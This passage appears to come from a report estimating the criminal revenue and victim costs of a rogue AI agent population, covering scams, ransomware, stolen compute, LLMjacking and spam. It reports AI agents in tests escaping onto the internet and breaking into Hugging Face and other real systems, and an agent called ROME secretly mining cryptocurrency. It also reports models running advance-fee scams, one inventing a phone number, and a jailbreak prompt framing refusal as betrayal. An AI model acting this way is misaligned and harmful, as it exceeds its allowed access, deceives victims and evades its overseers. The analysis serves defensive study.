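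With 22 people, that gap amounts to about six volunteers. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so they were probably less skilled than professional scammers, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI didn't have to do the hard part, getting a stranger to reply. The trial is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than current human scammers.

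Squire's trial in November 2026 tested whether current models would run a scam. Ten models played a seller who offers free patio furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. The buyer sent money in 61% of the 1,200 conversations. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to payment on delivery. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was paid in 93% of its conversations. The most suspicious type of buyer wanted proof of the seller's identity and paid in only 21% of conversations. Kimi gave 16 of these buyers an invented phone number, and all 16 paid.

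The buyers were also AI models, told to want the furniture, so the 61% does not predict how people would behave. The trial's more useful findings are that several models will run the scam from a plain description, and that the seller's side cost under half a cent per payment for the four cheapest models. The trial did not cover setting up accounts, posting listings or moving the money.

Scams also suit slow hardware. Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, fast enough to write a 40-token chat message in less than two minutes. Gressel and colleagues delayed their agent's replies by minutes to make it seem human. In Squire's trial, a Qwen model about the size of the one on the TV boxes was paid in 74% of its conversations.

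Two million hijacked devices could run 133,000 copies of the model. At three short messages per conversation, those copies might finish about 37 million conversations a day. The true number would be much lower, because the model also has to read what the other person writes and may reason before answering. But even a hundredth of that would be 370,000 conversations a day, and it would be harder to find that many people who want free furniture than to answer them.

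### What official figures and scam operations show so far

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its report on 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports more than 22,000 of them, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The $893 million is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses that *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites from the same FBI data. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

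The FBI said its AI figures may be too low. They depend on victims noticing the AI, and someone who chatted for weeks with a convincing chatbot might never suspect it. The figures also describe people using AI as a tool, not agents acting for themselves.

INTERPOL (2026) warned in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The number seems to come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which measured revenue rather than profit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports Chainalysis's finding that scam operations with payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Investment Executive explains that Chainalysis compared scammers known to have bought AI tools with the rest. Large, well-run gangs are more likely to buy such tools and would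 have earned more than other scammers even without them, so AI's contribution could be much smaller than the ratio suggests.

The same data show no shift towards small thefts. Chainalysis reported, in text carried by Asia Times, that the average cryptocurrency scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, while total receipts rose from $12 billion to at least $14 billion. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by more than half. Scammers seem to have used their new tools to get more from each victim. However, $20 thefts may happen mostly outside cryptocurrency, and people rarely report them to the police.

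Inside the scam compounds, AI still mostly helps human workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. From late 2024 on, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and got back a translation or a draft reply. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that an AI could take over. None of the insiders described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers still cost less than paying a model provider. That may soon change, and the price difference would matter less to agents running on stolen computers.

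UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends* (2026), a United Nations overview of the first half of the year, still describes a scam industry staffed by people, many of them trafficked, though syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals. Open-weight models have removed one obstacle for criminals, the risk that a provider will ban them. In Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on as large a scale as they wanted. Agents that could set up their own operations would not depend on criminals having that skill.

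### Why revenue would not grow in step with the number of agents

If one agent can steal $10,000 a year, a million agents can steal $10 billion only while conversation is what limits revenue. Once conversation is nearly free, other steps limit revenue, above all the cash-out, which means turning stolen funds or credentials into money the attacker can spend.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why a thief who has somebody's bank password still needs human help. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they make sure that such transfers can be reversed. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who passes on stolen money through their own account, often believing it is a real job. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule keeps $900 as commission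 and wires $8,100 abroad. The wire transfer cannot be reversed, so when the bank takes back the $9,000, the victim recovers the full amount and the mule loses $8,100.

Most money mules can be used for only one transfer. The paper cites a Cisco estimate that there could be up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every one the available mules could handle. It also notes that sellers asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for the password. Whoever could empty the account kept the rest, which suggests that emptying it was the difficult part. More agents stealing passwords would mostly have added to the number left unused.

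Scams avoid some of this difficulty. In authorised payment fraud, the scammer tricks the victim into making the payment, so the bank sees its real customer on their usual device and has less reason to be suspicious. Banks still catch some of these payments. An 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The scammer also needs an account to receive the money, and the bank may freeze that account once victims complain.

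Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 agents each hold 100 conversations a day, and 1% of the people pay $200. That would bring in $2 million a day from 10,000 payments. But if the agents can open only 1,000 receiving accounts a day, and each account takes five payments before the bank closes it, they can collect only 5,000 payments, or $1 million. Doubling the number of agents would not increase that amount if the number of accounts stayed the same.

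The receiving account also sets a minimum size for thefts. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that using a deepfake to get past an identity check now costs about $20 and half an hour, and works against standard checks 58% of the time. At $20 per attempt, that makes about $35 for each account opened. If the account takes five payments, each payment costs $7 to receive, and the condition for a worthwhile conversation becomes

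p × (G − $7) > w

The $2 thefts in the earlier table then become unprofitable, however little the conversation costs. Approaching sceptical people also becomes more expensive, because some of them will report the account. If one conversation in 50 leads to a report that closes a $35 account, that adds 70 cents to the cost of each conversation, more than three times the assumed cost of the AI. The success rate needed to break even on a $200 theft rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%. This is still far below the 10% that a human scammer needs at $20 per conversation, but it would spare many of the people whom cheap conversation exposes. Accounts that collect only small sums might last longer, since fewer victims bother to complain.

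When accounts are scarce, scammers also have a reason to save them for large payments, which would fit the rise in the average cryptocurrency payment. Poorer victims would be most exposed where small payments are instant and accounts are easy to open.

Victims' money is finite too. A person can lose their life savings only once, although Herley notes that people who have fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up that offers to recover the money. The agents would also compete with an established fraud industry. INTERPOL, quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, cites one estimate that worldwide fraud losses were $442 billion in 2025. Some of the money a rogue AI population stole would otherwise have gone to human gangs, so victims' total losses would rise by less than the population's revenue.

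Florêncio and Herley expect this rivalry to push down returns for everybody. New thieves keep arriving as long as theft pays better than the alternatives. Meanwhile, the pool of money shrinks because banks tighten their checks and a steady stream of scam messages makes even inexperienced users wary. Agents copied from the same model might compete especially hard, since they would tend to think of the same tricks and approach the same people. The Chainalysis data reported by The Next Web hint at falling returns, with AI-linked operations having nine times the activity of the others but only 4.5 times the revenue. This evidence is weak because the gangs differ in many other ways.

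### Which of these limits AI could loosen

AI removes most of the cost of conversation and translation, and forged identity documents already make accounts easier to open. AI could also ease the shortage of money mules. Recruiting a mule takes the same kind of persuasion as the scam itself, except that the agent poses as an employer instead of a lover, so an agent that can talk victims into paying could probably talk other people into passing the money on. More mules would raise the maximum revenue, but each could still be used only briefly, and each one who lost $8,100 would also have a reason to go to the police.

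A rogue agent may also have less need than a human criminal to convert its takings into ordinary money, because it could spend cryptocurrency directly on any computing service that accepts it. Cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse, but the funds can sometimes be seized. The Next Web reports that authorities have had $4.4 billion frozen in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. An agent does not risk arrest, but it would have to hire or deceive a person for any step that requires physical presence, such as showing an identity card at a bank branch.

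AI has much less influence over how much money victims have, how long banks hold suspicious payments, and how many rival scammers target the same people. Better persuasion can get a larger share of a victim's savings, but the size of those savings still limits how much a scam can take.

Cheap conversation also weakens one of Herley's proposed defences, which was to flood scammers with plausible false victims who never pay. An hour of wasted conversation costs an AI scammer a few cents, much less than a gang loses when a human scammer wastes an hour. False victims can still be useful if they get the scammer to name a receiving account, which a bank can then close. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes an AI system that talked to real scammers over five months for this purpose. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, scammers reveal these details only late in a conversation,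 so the false victim has to avoid suspicion until then. An AI false victim would cost as little to run as an AI scammer, and the scammer would still have to pay to replace each exposed account.

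## Break-ins, extortion and the cost of cleaning up

A scam victim loses roughly what the scammer gains. But when somebody breaks into a company's computers, most of the loss comes afterwards, and the company bears it even if the intruder earns nothing. Staff have to notice the intrusion and work out which machines and passwords the intruder reached. They may have to shut systems down, which stops sales or production, and then wipe and reinstall them. They have to notify customers and the authorities, and some victims also pay a ransom. Later the company spends more to prevent another break-in.

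The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 set off most of this chain without producing any criminal revenue. OpenAI was testing how well two models could break into computers, and its agents pursued the task in a way it had not intended, by looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first got onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

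Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the response. Staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They replaced the stolen passwords and access keys, and began replacing others as a precaution. They also hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their own access keys. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of an article in The Register, adds that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The clean-up grew because the agents had scattered code from the test across the servers, and it looked like software for hiding an intruder. Whenever staff could not tell the difference, they rebuilt the system.

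OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents reached the internet. On 27 June, an alert had led staff to discover agents misusing an internal service in the same kind of test, but the staff let the test continue. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, began rebuilding the affected systems and, on 25 July, stopped running the research model behind most of the attack. Nobody could shut down a rogue AI population in this way, so its victims might clean up one intrusion and then face another.

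### What ransomware costs its victims

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks than in 2024, but only 28% of victims paid, so total payments hardly changed from the previous year's $892 million.

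The damage was far larger than the ransoms. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone cost more than $2.5 billion, about three times all the ransoms traced that year. Refusing to pay does not avoid the disruption. The casino company MGM Resorts paid nothing after an attack in 2023 and still estimated its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

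For more ordinary victims, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives an average recovery cost of $1.7 million, up 11% in a year, while the median ransom payment fell from $1 million to $769,000. Sophos, which sells security products, surveyed 2,158 organisations that had been hit by ransomware. A few very large answers could have inflated the average recovery cost. The survey also seems to leave out very small firms, since its "small" organisations have 100 to 250 employees. This may be why its median payment is 13 times the $59,565 that Chainalysis found.

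These sources allow a rough estimate of the cost multiplier. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. That implies about 4,300 in the first half of 2025, or 8,600 for the whole year at the same rate. At Sophos' average of $1.7 million each, recovery would have cost about $15 billion, 18 times the ransoms traced. If the true average were a quarter as large, the multiplier would still be between four and five. Neither estimate includes victims the gangs never named or what everyone else spends on defence.

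Large firms suffer the largest single losses, but small ones are worse at stopping an attack in time. In Sophos' survey, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attackers before they could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Public bodies seem to be in a particularly weak bargaining position, as 72% of the local and state governments in the survey paid the attackers, compared with 32% of retailers.

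Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm cyberattacks do to hospitals and schools. One attack in 2025 hit DaVita, a dialysis company whose patients cannot put off treatment until the computers work again. Ransoms and repair bills don't capture the harm from delayed treatment. Estimates based on lost revenue also leave out the lessons and staff time that schools lose when their systems are down.

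### Why most poorly protected people escape attack

Most internet users ignore much of the security advice they get, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain this by arguing that other attacks, like scams, have to make money on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing the name will occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts they opened would be worth.

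*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. An attack is scalable if doubling that number adds little to the cost, as with mass email. Attacks that take work on each victim are not scalable, so the attacker has to choose targets, as a human scammer does.

Suppose one user in 100,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in every ten attempts to break even. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is about 10,000 times as common among profitable targets as among everybody else:

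required ratio = (success rate needed to break even) / (share of users who are profitable targets) = 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000

Signs that good are very rare. By the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women who have breast cancer as in women who do not. In his example, the attacker's method of choosing targets would reach fewer than 1% of the profitable ones. The rest escape because the attacker cannot find them, however weak their passwords are.

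If AI made each attempt 100 times cheaper, one success in 1,000 would be enough and the required ratio would fall to 100. If attempts became 10,000 times cheaper, the ratio would be 1, and the attacker could break even by choosing targets at random. In a 2010 talk quoted in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said that when attacks are that cheap, "you attack everyone as often as possible." An agent that can read a stranger's public posts for a few cents can also look for details like the dog's name.

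Access to hacked companies, like stolen bank passwords, is easier to get than to turn into money. According to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ, cited by The Record, the average price of access to a hacked victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because sellers had more than buyers could use. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these sellers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs received. Cheaper break-ins would therefore add to the surplus, and ransom income might grow only slowly.

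The victims' costs would grow faster, because a company that finds an intruder has to investigate and clean up whether or not the intruder could have profited. The cost multiplier would therefore rise with the number of agents. Some agents also would not need to sell their access, since they could use a hijacked computer to run on.

AI may make extortion itself take less work. Arete (2026), a company that helps ransomware victims, found that gangs appeared to be using AI more often to search stolen files for information that victims would pay to keep secret. If this works well, ransom income would grow along with the number of break-ins.

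### What agents have done to real targets

People directed the best-documented malicious campaign using AI so far. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. The group broke into only a handful of the targets.

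Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 but gives no starting date, so we don't know how long it went unnoticed. Over the next ten days, its staff worked out the extent of the attacks, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, which then had to carry out their own investigations. Claude had hindered its users by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. The campaign is good evidence that agents can attack many organisations at once with little human labour, but weaker evidence about a rogue AI population, which would not have a state's hackers to check its work and, if cut off from commercial providers, would not have a model as capable as Claude.

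In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error in the test environment had given it to them. As at OpenAI, the models were pursuing assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no evidence of any other goal.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to its exercise. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude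 Opus 4.6.

These intrusions went unnoticed for much longer than the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the first three at the end of July, though the earliest had happened in April. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. When it contacted the victims of the first three, the two organisations it reached had not detected anything. They could start checking their systems and changing passwords only because Anthropic told them. A rogue agent has no owner to warn its victims, so many of them might never know, and counts of reported intrusions would be too low.

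Mythos 5 also had trouble obtaining resources. Even a very capable model can find it harder to make a small purchase than to break into a system. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried to find payment credentials and cryptocurrency online to pay for the number. This failed, so it had to look for a free email service instead.

Agents have so far changed cybercrime less than these cases might suggest. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks security threats, concluded in September that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods. The number of ransomware victims rose 45% over the same period, but this cannot simply be attributed to AI because the number was already rising fast.

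### The cost of attempts that fail

The research model that scanned 9,000 targets broke into one of them. A large population of such agents would make even the organisations that weren't broken into spend more on security.

Suppose each attempt on a company has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Ten attempts a year give about a 1% chance of at least one break-in, while 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance. To bring the risk back to 1%, the company would have to make each attempt 100 times less likely to succeed. This assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model would tend to try the same tricks, so a defence that stopped one copy might stop many, and the risk would grow more slowly.

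Part of the extra work is patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws. Companies often delay a patch to test it and choose a quiet time to restart systems. Recorded Future expects them to have less time for this, because AI-assisted research is uncovering more flaws and could help skilled attackers exploit them sooner. Hurried patches would sometimes break working systems, which adds to the cost of the attacks. Faster patching would not prevent the half of ransomware attacks in Sophos' survey that began with a malicious email or phishing.

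Monitoring also has to become continuous, because agents can attack at any hour. The Hugging Face attack happened mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees. That is about 4% of the staff at a company with 100 people, and less than 0.1% at a company with 5,000. Small firms can share the expense by hiring an outside service, but they still pay more per employee.

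Some devices cannot be patched because their makers no longer issue security updates. SANS describes a case in which attackers used an unpatched webcam on a company's network to spread ransomware. The owner of such a device can isolate it from the rest of the network, monitor it closely or throw it away while it still works. If a $200 camera would last ten years but its maker stops issuing patches after five, replacing it then raises the owner's cost from $20 a year to $40.

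Firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out, may be more urgent to replace than webcams. Among the ransomware attacks in Sophos' survey that began with a software flaw, a stolen login or a guessed password, 21% started at a firewall and 3% at a connected device such as a webcam.

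## Theft of computing power

A rogue AI agent needs a computer to run on before it can scam anyone or break into a company, and nobody pays for one on its behalf. Computing power would therefore be one of the first things it tried to steal. The theft would keep the agent running and could also bring in money, because a hijacked computer can mine cryptocurrency and people will pay for cheap access to a hijacked AI account. Neither kind of income requires a victim to approve a payment or a money mule to pass it on.

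Criminals already steal computing power in several ways. In cryptojacking, they use someone else's computer or cloud account to mine cryptocurrency. They can also hijack a cloud account, often with a stolen password or access key, and start new machines at the account holder's expense. In stolen model access, or LLMjacking, they use someone else's account, key or server to run AI models.

### What illegal mining earns

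Bitcoin and similar currencies pay new coins to the miner whose computer first solves a mathematical puzzle. A single computer rarely wins, so miners join pools, which divide each reward in proportion to the computing power each member supplied. When thieves mine on other people's computers, the victims pay for the hardware and electricity.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, measured how much thieves had earned by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and found that about 1.2 million were mining programs or supporting software. They extracted the wallet addresses that received the coins and looked up the payments in the mining pools' public records. Grouping programs that shared wallets or servers into campaigns, they found at least 2,235 that had mined Monero,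 a cryptocurrency that hides who paid whom. Between July 2014 and April 2019, these campaigns collected about 741,000 coins, or 4.4% of all Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million when the pools paid out. That is about $12 million a year, compared with the $820 million in ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced for 2025.

The true total was higher, because the study excluded mining inside web browsers, which stops when the visitor leaves the page, and one popular pool did not publish its payments. Most thieves still earned very little. The ten largest campaigns took $38 million of the $58 million, while 99% of campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each. A mining program cost about $35 on underground forums, so it was easy to start. Avoiding detection was much harder, and some programs mined only when the computer was idle, or slowed down when the user opened the list of running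 programs.

Mining income also has a ceiling. Monero creates 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or about 158,000 a year, however many computers compete for them. At $200 a coin, roughly the 2022 price, a year's coins are worth about $32 million. Even at ten times that price, a rogue AI population that took over all Monero mining would earn only about $320 million a year. The agents could mine other currencies too, but each extra machine would mostly take coins from other miners.

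### Why victims lose so much more than miners earn

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) by Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security. Sysdig traced about $8,100 in Monero to TeamTNT, a gang that mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud machines, and estimated the victims' bills at $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar the gang earned.

Sysdig calculated the $430,000 from the number of coins mined, not from actual bills. Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking* reports that mining one coin took about $11,000 of time on a server rented from Amazon, and that the gang's known wallets had received about 40 coins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that the gang may have had other wallets. Counting the coins in those wallets would raise the victims' costs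 and the gang's earnings in proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged. But the ratio would fall to about 27 if Monero were worth $400 a coin instead of about $200.

The ratio also assumes that every coin came from cloud time charged at full price. This is reasonable when thieves start new machines on a stolen account. But if someone already rents a server at a fixed hourly price, a miner slows the server without raising the bill. Owners of infected office and home computers pay for more electricity, and their machines wear out faster. Multiplying Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's $58 million by 53 gives about $3 billion, but this is not a meaningful estimate of victims' losses.

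Attackers still commonly mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) describes a botnet whose operators directed it to new control servers by changing four words in a poem. Microsoft (2026), which sells cloud computing and security, reported that attackers had installed mining software through Kestra, a program that automates tasks on servers.

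### The trade in stolen model access

Stolen model access can cost a victim far more in a day than most mining campaigns earned in total. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases investigated by the company's security consultants. Some victims had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million before the thieves' access ended, according to David's *LLMjacking* (2026). These figures may overstate typical losses, because Google sells security services and companies that call in investigators have probably lost more than most. Still, they are actual charges, whereas the $100,000 a day that Sysdig gave in 2024 was only a potential cost.

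With $100,000, a rogue AI population could run more than six million scam conversations at 1.5 cents each, the cost in Squire's trial.

Human thieves often resell the access they steal. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, explains that resellers cannot profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many use stolen keys. David cites Jet Night, a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

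Sysdig found the usage records of another reseller. According to Information Security Buzz, its customers had used more than two billion tokens in four and a half days, at an estimated cost to the account holders of nearly $50,000. At that rate, the bill would be about $330,000 a month. SecurityBrief UK reports that access cost $30 a month, so the reseller would have needed about 11,000 customers to earn as much as the account holders lost. With 500 customers, it would have earned $15,000 a month, about one twenty-second of their losses.

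The $50,000 estimate may be too high. Most of it was for Claude 3 Opus, at an average of $45 per million tokens. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text the model read and $75 for text it wrote, so the estimate seems to be based on equal amounts of each. If customers sent nine tokens for every one they received, the average price would have been $21, less than half as much.

Attempts at this kind of theft are common. Techzine reports that decoy servers run by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. This figure indicates how often criminals look for victims, but it doesn't measure how much computing power they steal.

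### Running agents on stolen machines

The mining ratio does not apply to an agent that uses stolen computing power to run itself. A miner runs up a large cloud bill to produce a small amount of cryptocurrency, which would buy only a small fraction of the computing power the victim paid for. An agent that runs directly on the hijacked machine can use all of that computing power.

Renting one H100 chip at $3 an hour, in line with Air and colleagues' prices, costs about $26,000 a year. The table shows how many chips $1 million of stolen cloud time would support.

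| What the thief does with $1 million of cloud time | Value to the thief | H100s it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mines Monero, sells it and rents chips | $19,000 | 0.7 |
| Runs agents on the stolen machines | $1,000,000 | 38 |

For agents that run on stolen machines, the criminal revenue used to calculate the cost multiplier has to include the value of the computing power they would otherwise have had to buy. Including it lowers the multiplier from about 53 to about 1, excluding the costs of clean-up and defence.

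This would lower the total cost only if the agents needed a fixed amount of computing power. A year of computing on 38 chips would cost victims $53 million if the agents obtained it through mining, but $1 million if they stole it directly. However, agents that copy themselves onto every machine they can reach would steal as much computing power as they could, and victims' cloud bills would be as large as with mining. The population could be up to 53 times larger, and the additional agents could run scams and break into companies. The total cost could therefore be higher even though the multiplier for stolen computing power is lower.

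The agents are unlikely to gain the full 53-fold advantage, because Monero mining works on ordinary processors, and many of the servers that miners hijack lack the graphics chips that capable models need. The agents would also spend some of the stolen computing time looking for their next machine.

Household devices are also a wasteful way to run agents. If two million hijacked TV boxes and routers each used an extra 5 watts around the clock, and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owners would together pay about $13 million a year for computing power that rents for about $1 million, a multiplier of 13. Each owner would pay less than $7 a year and might never notice.

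Some people have already used stolen models to run their own agents. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how Sysdig watched somebody use an unprotected model server to run an automated hacking tool in June 2026. The tool also requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that the server did not have, so its developer had apparently switched from paid services to a free one. The targets were practice systems on private networks, and Clark says the developer's intentions are unclear. Zenity Labs, part of another security vendor, caught three operators using its decoy servers in similar ways between March and May. People directed the agents in all these cases.

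Clark cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password by default. The count does not show how many of the servers have graphics chips or a model good enough to run an agent, so their combined computing power could be much smaller than one would expect from 175,000 servers.

### AI agents and cryptocurrency mining

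At least one AI agent has mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the incident, which occurred while the team was training an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the alerts kept returning at times when the agent was using tools and running code.

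The agent had diverted some of the graphics chips from training to mining and opened a hidden connection from one of the servers to an outside computer. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that no prompt called for either action and that neither was necessary for the assigned tasks. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises tasks. The team then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

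The matching times are good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, started the mining. They do not show that it wanted money or planned to spend it. ROME used chips that its developers had already given it, and the developers could stop it. A rogue agent would have to find machines, keep them and manage a wallet without help.

By contrast, people wrote the instructions for the malicious agent that the security company Symantec described in October 2026. Its operators sent the full instructions to a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent was meant to use hijacked models to plan attacks on other computers, steal passwords and install mining software. It could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

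*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on instructions given to an AI model. The instructions included about 74 tools, described reading secret keys as ordinary development work, and cast the model as a fictional companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. The next day, a request from a different address contained a script to install Monero-mining software. The script seemed designed for servers that manage cameras.

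This design combines both uses of stolen computing power, running the agent on one victim's model and using other victims' machines to earn money. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent would have worked. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques.

### How the theft ends and who pays the bill

An unusually large bill is often the clearest sign of stolen cloud time, but it may arrive too late. Until recently, a Google Cloud budget only sent an alert when spending passed a limit, and the charges continued. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes the caps that Google made generally available in November. They cover six services, including access to Google's Gemini models, and pause new use of a service when spending on it reaches the limit. They do not cover ordinary virtual machines,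 so thieves with wide access to an account could run miners or agents on those instead.

The caps have other weaknesses. An account holder can raise or remove a cap at any time, and so could a thief with a stolen administrator password. Caps also reset on the first day of each month, so a stolen key could start working again unless someone had revoked it. A cap blocks legitimate use as well, so the owner's customers may lose service after a thief has spent the budget. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends usage quotas for different groups of employees and alerts for sudden increases, which would limit this damage.

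Revoking a stolen key ends the theft at once if the thief has no other way in. Microsoft found that an attack on RAGFlow, a program that connects AI models to a company's documents, included code that would have captured any new model-access keys the staff entered, so replacing the old key would have given the attackers the new one.

Faster detection reduces each victim's loss, but it can raise the total if agents easily find new accounts. Suppose an agent uses $5,000 of computing power a day and each hijacked account costs $10,000 to clean up. If the owner takes 20 days to notice, the agent gets $100,000 of computing power from one account, and the owner loses $110,000. If owners notice after one day, each loses only $15,000, but the agent needs 20 accounts to get the same computing power, and their owners lose $300,000 in total. Fast detection saves money overall only if it makes accounts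 scarce enough to shrink the agent population.

Cloud contracts generally make the customer responsible for whatever happens on the account. Providers sometimes cancel fraudulent charges as a goodwill gesture, but customers usually cannot count on it. A provider that cancels a $100,000 bill takes on the loss, but may lose less than $100,000. If the electricity and wear cost $40,000, it loses that amount when the machines would otherwise have been idle, and close to the full $100,000 when it could have rented them to someone else.

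A self-hosted model server may have no bill to dispute and no provider watching for fraud. Its owner pays for the electricity and puts up with a slower machine. Clark notes that an owner who leaves a server open to the internet is probably not checking its records either, so agents could remain there much longer than on a cloud account that costs its owner $100,000 a day.

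## Spam, automated traffic and advertising fraud

The owner of a hijacked cloud account eventually gets a bill, but the costs of spam (unsolicited bulk email) and fake web visits are spread so thinly that few people notice their own share. This makes the total harder to measure. Spam is the best-measured case. It has been endemic for decades, and researchers have estimated both what it earns its senders and what it costs everyone else.

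### What spam earns and what it costs

In 2008 a team of computer scientists took over part of Storm, a working spam botnet, to find out how often spam leads to a sale. Some of Storm's hijacked machines sent emails and others relayed orders to them. The team ran eight copies of the relay software and altered the orders passing through, so that links in some emails led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. These sites recorded each attempt to buy but took no card details.

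Over 26 days, the team tracked about 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails brought roughly 10,500 visitors to the site, and 28 of them tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails. Their orders came to $2,732. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put Storm's pharmacy sales at around $9,500 on each day of the campaign, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. Hiring someone else's botnet to send the 348 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the value of the orders. This kind of spam therefore seems to have been profitable only for people who controlled their own botnets.

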